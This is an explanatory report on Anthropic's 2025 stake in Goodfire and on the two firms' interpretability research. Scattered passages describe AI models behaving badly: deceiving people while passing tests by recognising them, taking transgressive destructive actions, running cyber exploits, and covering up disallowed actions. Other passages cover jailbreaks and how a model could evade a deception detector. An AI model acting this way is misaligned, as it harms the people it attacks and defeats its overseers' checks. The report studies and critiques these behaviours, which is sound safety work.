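# Goodfire and Anthropic: the 2025 investment and the two interpretability programmes

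## What did Anthropic invest in Goodfire?

In April 2025 Anthropic made its first direct investment in another company, buying a small stake in Goodfire. It reportedly put in $1 million of a $50 million funding round, probably for about 0.5% of the company. Goodfire studies what happens inside artificial intelligence (AI) models and sells tools for changing it. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both companies are based in San Francisco and research mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it.

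### The two companies

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president. Another founder, Chris Olah, had worked on interpretability at OpenAI and continued that work at Anthropic. The company earns its money by selling access to Claude. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, says that as a public benefit corporation it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

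Like Anthropic, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, but it is younger and much smaller. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had co-founded, and McGrath had started the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Goodfire soon hired other well-known interpretability researchers. Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* names Lee Sharkey, an early user of sparse autoencoders (explained below) on language models, and Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

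### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns text into numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which has an activation, a single number, for each input. Interpreting a model by naming each neuron after the inputs that raise its activation often fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge might also be active for legal boilerplate or computer code.

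Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts people can recognise. The best-known is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic researchers reported finding in Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. It was active when the model read about the bridge in any of several languages and when it was shown photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find the feature. They then forced the feature to ten times its highest normal level and asked the model about its physical form. The model said it was the bridge. This second experiment matters more because it showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and did not merely accompany the topic.

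Superposition is the usual explanation for why concepts sit in patterns of neurons rather than in single neurons. It is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each concept can be treated as a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. A space with 1,000 axes has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two concepts stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly whenever both are present. Most text involves only a small share of the concepts a model stores, so the interference stays small and the model can store far more concepts than it has neurons.

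A sparse autoencoder is a tool for unpacking this. It is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into features, few of which are active at once. Write *x* for the list of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder turns *x* into a longer list of strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, one for each candidate feature and none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the original from them:

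x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant and each *d* is the direction that belongs to one feature, with its length held at one. Training pushes down the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones, and the second grows when the autoencoder uses many features or strong ones. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had room for about 34 million features. The formula doesn't specify what a feature represents, so a person or another model had to work that out from the inputs that activated it.

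A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Suppose a user asks which city lies at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. A plausible circuit would run from the bridge feature to a San Francisco feature, and then to the answer. A researcher can test that guess by switching off the bridge feature and checking whether the San Francisco feature and the answer also disappear.

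The science here is still unsettled. In 2026, Goodfire argued that single neurons are easier to read than the field had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) found this claim well worked out but doubted that anyone can tell whether it holds for the labs' unpublished models.

### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire's first product, Ember, turned these methods into a paid service. Goodfire released it in December 2024 and described it as the first hosted interface of its kind. Customers sent requests over the internet, and Goodfire ran the model. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire fed text through Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and recorded the activations. It then trained sparse autoencoders on those recordings and used a language model to label the resulting features. Customers could turn these features up or down.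 To find the right ones, they could search by keyword, describe the behaviour they wanted and let Ember choose, or supply sets of good and bad example chats and have Ember find the features that distinguished them.

In one demonstration, Goodfire set the features for celebrity names and fame to negative values. The altered model still recognised Brad Pitt's name, but described the actor as "a human who designs and creates things". SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) reported that a developer could also trace a wrong answer to the components that produced it and disable them, but Ho told Fast Company that such intervention "remains crude and at a high level and not precise".

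Ember was cheap, at $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), depending on the size of the model. Goodfire also sold more expensive research projects, in which its own researchers worked with a client. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam, puts the price of these projects at up to seven figures, so a single client can pay Goodfire as much as Anthropic reportedly invested. Goodfire has since launched Silico, a research platform that costs $1,000 per user per month.

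### From the seed round to the Series A

The connection between the two companies began with Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Menlo already owned shares in Anthropic when the two launched the Anthology Fund on 17 July 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Menlo Ventures Launch $100 Million AI Startup Fund*. The fund backs young companies, mostly ones that build on Anthropic's technology. Anthropic described it as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo". Anthropic's contribution was to give the startups access to its products and research, and $25,000 in credits for using its models. Verdict reported that Anthropic would have no financial stake in any of the startups, and that Menlo's investments would start at around $100,000.

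Four weeks later, Goodfire announced that it had raised $7 million in a seed round, the first money a startup raises from professional investors. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, listed Menlo, but not Anthropic, among the other investors. Menlo invested through the Anthology Fund, and Goodfire was one of the fund's first investments.

A larger round, the Series A, followed on 17 April 2025. Menlo led it, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* also lists Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons as investors. Dario Amodei provided a statement calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner responsible for the deal, joined Goodfire's board.

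Accounts differ on whether Anthropic invested in Goodfire directly or through the Anthology Fund. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* reported that Anthropic invested $1 million through the fund. First-hand statements indicate that it invested directly. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Das writes that the Anthology Fund invested at the seed stage and that Anthropic was joining the new round with its "first direct investment into another company". The Information also reported it as Anthropic's first investment in another startup, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. In addition, the fund held Menlo's money, so an investment from it would have been Menlo's, and Goodfire would have had no reason to list Anthropic separately as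 an investor. AIM Research most likely confused the fund's 2024 investment with Anthropic's own investment in 2025.

The $1 million figure is less secure than the route. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo gave an amount for Anthropic when they announced the round.

### How large the stake is

Anthropic's $1 million was 2% of Goodfire's $50 million round. The share of the company it bought depends on the valuation, which Goodfire did not announce. Contrary Research gives $200 million and AIM Research $250 million, but neither specifies whether its figure is the valuation before the new money went in ("pre-money") or after ("post-money"). The two figures may well be consistent, since $200 million before a $50 million round is $250 million after it. An investor's share is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation, so Anthropic got 0.5% if $200 million was the post-money figure and 0.4%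 if it was the pre-money one.

Anthropic's stake shrank in February 2026, when Goodfire raised a $150 million Series B led by B Capital at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Issuing new shares reduces the fraction held by anyone who does not buy some. Work-Bench, an early investor, described the round as "bringing the company's valuation to $1.25B", which sounds like a post-money figure. If so, the new investors got 150/1,250, or 12%, and each earlier holder kept 88% of its previous fraction.

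| If the $200 million Series A valuation was | Stake after Series A | Stake after Series B | Value at the Series B price |
|---|---|---|---|
| post-money | 0.50% | 0.44% | $5.5 million |
| pre-money | 0.40% | 0.35% | $4.4 million |

The table assumes that Anthropic invested exactly $1 million, that it neither bought nor sold shares afterwards, and that the whole $150 million was spent on new shares. It also leaves out any extra shares that Goodfire set aside for employees, which would lower the percentages slightly further. If $1.25 billion was instead the pre-money valuation, the two stakes would be about 0.45% and 0.36%, so the choice of valuation makes little difference.

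The amount matters more, since it is the least certain number here. But even if Anthropic had invested five times as much, it would have owned at most 2.5% of Goodfire after the Series A. The money wasn't significant to Anthropic either, which had announced a $3.5 billion funding round the month before. The investment could still turn out well. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks about buying Goodfire at a price that would have made the stake worth roughly $18 million to $22 million.

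Anthropic probably did not invest in the Series B, though the public lists of investors don't settle the question. Goodfire's own list omits Anthropic but ends with "and others". The press release, carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), is stronger evidence because it lists returning and new investors separately. It names five returning investors, including Menlo and Lightspeed but not Anthropic, and the phrase "and others" appears only after the new investors. A company raising money has good reason to mention Anthropic if it can. Goodfire did so on a page for customers, which advertised "$59M from Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and other leading investors", although Anthropic had supplied perhaps a sixtieth of that money.

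### What came with the money

Investors sometimes negotiate a board seat, a right to see the company's accounts and plans, or a commercial contract along with their shares. Goodfire and Menlo mentioned no such terms for Anthropic when they announced the Series A, nor did Goodfire when it announced the Series B. The only board seat they made public in the Series A went to Das. Private agreements may exist, since startups rarely publish their investors' terms, but a holder of half a percent would not normally have the bargaining power to get much.

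It is also unclear from the announcements whether Goodfire could study Claude's internal workings. Such access would be worth far more to an interpretability company than $1 million. Reading a model's activations requires running the model with its weights (the numbers that training produces), and Anthropic does not release Claude's. Goodfire did say in April 2025 that it was planning "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers", meaning companies that train the most capable models, but it did not name them. The Anthology Fund offered credits for using Claude as any paying customer would, some access to Anthropic's research, and events. Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) describes one of these events, a half-day of technical talks by Anthropic staff at the company's headquarters.

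Menlo is the more important link. It owns part of Anthropic and runs a fund with Anthropic's help. It also invested in all three of Goodfire's rounds, led the second, and has a partner, Das, on Goodfire's board. Directors are supposed to act for the company whose board they sit on, and nothing public suggests that Das has done otherwise. Still, if Goodfire had to choose between its own interests and Anthropic's, Menlo would have money in both companies and its partner would have a vote on the decision.

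## Why did Anthropic invest, and what was the 2027 goal?

Anthropic invested in Goodfire because Dario Amodei considered interpretability one of the most promising routes to AI that people can understand and control, and thought the research was moving too slowly. Anthropic also hoped to profit from the technology. A week after the deal, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By December 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to check its new models and had found some problems that way, but had not shown that interpretability could detect most of them.

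### Two statements from April 2025

The 2027 goal and Amodei's reason for the investment come from different statements. In Goodfire's funding announcement of 17 April, Amodei explained the investment by calling interpretability "among the best bets", without giving a date or target.

Amodei gave the 2027 goal a week later in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on his own website, and added that Anthropic was "also investing in interpretability startups". The goal was for Anthropic's own research, and the essay doesn't name Goodfire or make the goal depend on a startup. The investment was a way to help research outside Anthropic.

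Amodei thanked Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath for feedback on the essay, and Eric Ho later thanked Anthropic's Chris Olah for feedback on one of his own essays. Such exchanges are ordinary in a field this small and are not evidence that Goodfire helped set the goal.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts by contrasting AI models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody writes a language model's behaviour this way. Developers choose the data and the training method, and the internal mechanisms that result are as hard to predict as the exact shape of a plant.

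This makes deception hard to rule out, because training might produce a model that misleads people or seeks power but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Amodei compares relying on behaviour alone to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but no one should trust them. The same ignorance makes it hard to show that the danger is real. In April 2025 Amodei thought that, outside somewhat artificial experiments, nobody had solid evidence of models developing a general drive to deceive people for power. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found convincing and others found laughable.

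Misuse poses a similar problem. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusals. The developer learns of each jailbreak only when someone tries it. Amodei suggests that developers might be able to block jailbreaks systematically if they could see what dangerous knowledge a model held and how prompts released it.

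Amodei's optimism in the essay rests on recent results with features and circuits. For example, when a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei notes that researchers could not trace a model's reasoning like this a year earlier. He hopes the work will lead to a "brain scan" that is very likely to find many kinds of problem, including lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, correct it through training and scan it again. However, he warns against training directly on the scan's results.

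Amodei would "bet strongly" on such a scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the features Anthropic had so far found in Claude 3 Sonnet were perhaps 3% of the total. Anthropic had also traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

Meanwhile, Amodei thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, powerful AI would come three to nine years before the scan that was supposed to check it. He called this a race and proposed several ways to narrow the gap:

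- Other AI companies, universities and independent researchers should put more effort into interpretability. Anthropic's investment in startups belongs here.
- Governments should require AI companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. Amodei opposed making scans compulsory, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify.
- The United States should restrict chip exports to China. A lead of one or two years would let democratic countries spend some of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

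The proposals assume that more effort would speed up the research considerably. The previous year's progress partly supports this, but it can't show whether the remaining problems are the same kind as those researchers had already solved.

Amodei was open about the commercial motive. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations of decisions. The essay gives mortgage lending as one example of where opacity is a legal obstacle, since the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Amodei said rivals who disliked the prospect of Anthropic gaining this advantage should invest in interpretability too. A stake in Goodfire fits both motives, since a successful company could advance the science and show that customers will pay for it. But half a percent of a startup would give Anthropic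 very little of the profit, so helping the field looks like the more important reason.

### What the goal would require

The 2027 goal is much narrower than making AI interpretable. It requires only detecting most problems in a model, and a method can detect a problem without explaining its cause. Because the goal concerns only problems, researchers could also meet it without understanding most of a model's ordinary computation.

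That last limit matters a lot for safety. If a model has five serious flaws and a scan has an 80% chance of detecting each one independently, the scan will detect four on average, which counts as "most". But the chance that it detects all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it will miss at least one serious flaw about two times in three.

Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems", and he didn't attach a test to the goal. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year. The goal is best read as a statement of ambition. His actual prediction was his bet that the more demanding brain scan would be possible between 2030 and 2035.

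### The planted-flaw experiment

The essay's most direct evidence that interpretability can find problems is an experiment at Anthropic. A "red team" deliberately trained a flaw into a model (Amodei's example is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task), and several "blue teams" then had to work out what was wrong. Planting the flaw gave the researchers a known right answer against which to judge each investigation, which they lack with an ordinary model.

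Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. That is encouraging, but in the essay Amodei doesn't say how many teams there were or what access each had to the model, and he doesn't compare the teams that used interpretability with any that didn't. His account shows that the tools can help an investigation, but not whether the investigators needed them.

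The blue teams also had an advantage over a real auditor because they knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in a new model has to decide whether the model is sound or the search was too shallow.

### Nanda's doubts and Google DeepMind's change of course

That difficulty is central to the objections of Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda argued that interpretability would not become a highly reliable way to find deception in very advanced AI, though he had once believed it would. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily give innocent answers but would struggle to fake its internal workings. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks people who make this argument forget to hold interpretability to the same standard.

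It also has serious flaws. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations imperfectly and may lose the part that matters. Outside artificial experiments, researchers have no known correct answer to check their findings against, so they can't measure how much of a model they have understood. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their tidier circuits. A sufficiently capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with these tools.

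Above all, it is hard to prove that something is absent from a model. Finding a circuit for deception would be important evidence, but failing to find one would mean little unless researchers knew they had looked everywhere. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

He still wants the research to continue, as one layer of defence among several. Even an unreliable layer can be useful if it catches dangerous models that other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and interpretability also misses 20%. If the failures are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get past both methods, but if both methods miss the same models, 20% still get past and interpretability adds nothing.

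Nanda and Amodei agree on more than they seem to. Amodei didn't claim that interpretability was the only safeguard, and the 2027 goal covers most problems, not all. Nanda has in mind systems far more intelligent than people, and suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic could therefore meet its goal and Nanda could still be right. They do disagree about the brain scan for "even very advanced AI". Amodei would bet strongly on it, but Nanda does not expect human researchers to make it reliable. Nanda is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems took over the research.

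His pessimism went beyond deception. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda now saw the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would now work on practical safety problems and measure progress with "proxy tasks", tests that show whether a method helps.

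The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging each version by how accurately it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, but nobody knew how to judge from that score what the autoencoders were useful for. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector, and this mostly turned out to be false.

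The team's example of what it wanted instead came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, bad behaviour rose to about 8%. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones. It did not require a complete account of the model, and it uncovered a problem that the behavioural tests alone had missed.

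One reader objected to the change, replying to Nanda and colleagues that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Nanda's team didn't rule out that the more ambitious approach would work with enough time and money.

### Ho's case for optimism

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, written earlier in 2025, Eric Ho had already argued for continuing with the ambitious approach. His goal was AI that engineers can explain, debug and deliberately design. His first reason for thinking this achievable was that models contain a surprising amount of order. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by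 rotation.

Ho also thinks neural networks should be easier to study than living things. Biologists work with indirect and imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow. They can also hand much of the tedious work to AI, so their tools may improve as models do. The field had also barely begun, and Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time.

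These are good reasons to expect more discoveries, but they are a weaker answer to Nanda, because finding order in one part of a model does not show that nothing dangerous lies elsewhere. In the Evo 2 case, the researchers also knew what a correct tree of life looked like, whereas nobody has a comparable reference for how a model might deceive. Ho, who also has a commercial interest, agrees with Amodei about the race but concedes that success "is not guaranteed" and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

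Ho and Nanda agree most about debugging. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. Before the release, OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, and Ho argues that better tools might have let them find the cause. Nanda also expects interpretability to be useful for investigating odd behaviour that someone has already noticed.

### How far Anthropic had got by December 2026

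Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely when it assesses new models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability. For example, the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and that Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic could not have distinguished this from an innocent mistake by looking at the behaviour alone.

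A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, has made it easier to detect when models recognise a test without mentioning it. It describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, and it is trained to write descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports signs that Claude recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The method detected this recognition even when the models hardly ever mentioned it.

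Anthropic's researchers also ran another test with planted flaws, this time using AI agents as the investigators. Agents with the new method were better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the misalignment. This comparison is more informative than the one in Amodei's essay because it isolates the interpretability tool's contribution.

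Anthropic can detect certain problems by looking inside its models, including some that behavioural tests miss. Finding out whether it can detect most problems would require testing auditors on a large, varied set of flaws and counting how many they found and how often they raised false alarms. The individual findings in the system cards can't show this, because nobody knows how many problems went unnoticed.

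Anthropic's more recent targets were also more modest. A February 2026 goal, listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), required interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October. One useful clue that other tests had missed might meet that goal. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success, partly because interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before the model's release. The findings about models recognising tests without saying so suggest that it succeeded.

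But on 19 October, Anthropic retired the wider alignment goal that contained this target, without setting a new one. It said it wanted to think about which alignment goals were most effective. It also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Those tests would come closest to measuring reliability.

Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and capabilities have advanced roughly on his schedule. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Its risk assessments have also become slightly less reassuring. In February 2026 it called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low (though not negligible)". By November it rated misalignment risk "low", and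 Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards more immediate safety work and now spends part of its time investigating why such incidents happened. These investigations are valuable, but they begin after the damage is done and are a poor substitute for the 2027 goal of reliably detecting problems. Anthropic will almost certainly miss that goal if the deadline is the start of 2027. It still has time if the deadline is the end of the year, but it has not yet published a measure that would let others judge whether it had succeeded.

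## How do the two research programmes overlap and differ?

Anthropic and Goodfire come from the same small research community, use many of the same methods and have published together. Anthropic mainly studies Claude, while Goodfire studies models that anyone can download, its customers' models and models trained on scientific data. In autumn 2026 Goodfire researchers challenged superposition, the hypothesis on which Anthropic built much of its programme. The most important difference for safety is how interpretability should be used in training. Amodei wants it to remain an independent check on a model, whereas Goodfire also wants to use it to shape what the model learns.

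### Shared people and methods

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, and Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, worked together at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. A circuit they found in 2019 became a standard example of superposition. After Olah moved to Anthropic, the team there turned to language models in 2021. Amodei recalls that a few neurons in these models represented a single word or concept, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

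Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to get around this problem, and Goodfire adopted them too. In January 2025, Goodfire publicly released autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models.

Researchers from the two companies have co-written at least two reviews of the field. The first, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), included Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire among its authors. Its lead author, Lee Sharkey, was then at Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire.

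The second was a review of circuits research. Lin (2025) announced it in August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, a post on the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Decode repeated and extended Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. Because five organisations took part, the review is better evidence of collaboration across the field than of a special relationship created by Anthropic's investment.

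### Whose models they study

Anthropic has Claude's weights and has to decide whether each new version is safe to release, so most of its interpretability work is on Claude. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic tested on three Claude models and used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

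Anthropic also does some work on other companies' models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to demonstrate an improved way of reading the concepts in a model's middle layers.

Goodfire usually studies such open-weight models. This makes its findings easier for others to check, but it is unclear whether they apply to the unreleased models at frontier labs. Goodfire also works with partners in materials science and genomic medicine, often to learn from a model something that scientists don't already know.

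Goodfire's best-known scientific work is on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. It found the tree of life, which biologists already knew, in the model's activations. In early 2026 Goodfire reported a new finding from a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood, trained by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Goodfire found that the lengths of the fragments were an important signal for the model, which it described as a new class of biomarker for the disease. This gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test, but the signal needs checking in many more patients before doctors could use it.

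### The dispute over neurons

Until recently Goodfire accepted the usual account of superposition. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an earlier interview with Eric Ho, the host credited Goodfire with disentangling it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that there was much less to disentangle than the field believed.

Cammarata starts with the circuit he and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. He also thinks a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

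He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so one might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

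Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. His team examined Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. He argues that many neurons appear mixed because what they detect expanded gradually during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

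The essay drew some extravagant praise, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Other researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives three replies:

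- Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.
- Nanda found the work interesting, but did not think it changed the big picture of interpretability much.

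*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata and McGrath, 2026), appeared in November, after these replies. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the most strongly active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, the probability the model gave to the correct next token would typically have fallen by about 6%.

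This means that an investigator trying to explain one prediction could ignore most of the model's neurons with little effect on the result. The model couldn't permanently lose 92% of its neurons, though, because a different set is important for each token. A small average rise could also hide large errors on rare inputs, and having fewer neurons to read does not make each one understandable.

Tigges and colleagues therefore also tested whether they could describe what the neurons did. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model, given only the description, distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and a more impressive test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement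 could have repaired. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

The paper largely answers Potts's complaint about a hunch, but its sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above 7.8%. Although the share fell, the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold because the largest model had so many more. Explaining a single prediction may therefore get harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

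The choice of text also matters, because an explanation that works only on ordinary text would not help with the unusual inputs that safety researchers most need to understand. testingthewaters asked which text Goodfire had used, and suggested trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

Some evidence in Goodfire's favour came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it was adding "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

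*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

Neurons are clearly more useful than most researchers thought in 2023, but this doesn't refute superposition. A model can still spread one concept over many neurons even if each neuron has a job we can describe. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Cammarata himself accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's objection also stands, since describing a model's parts is much easier than explaining how billions of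 connections between them produce its behaviour.

### Whether to train on what interpretability finds

In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, Amodei warns against training a model until the feature behind a bad behaviour disappears. He compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers hold back during training to measure what a model has really learned. Ordinary alignment training might teach a model only to appear well behaved. Interpretability can reveal this as long as the training hasn't influenced what interpretability measures.

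Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its activations. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the detector misses. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it does not favour honesty. When the detector finds no deception after training, the developer cannot tell which of the two happened.

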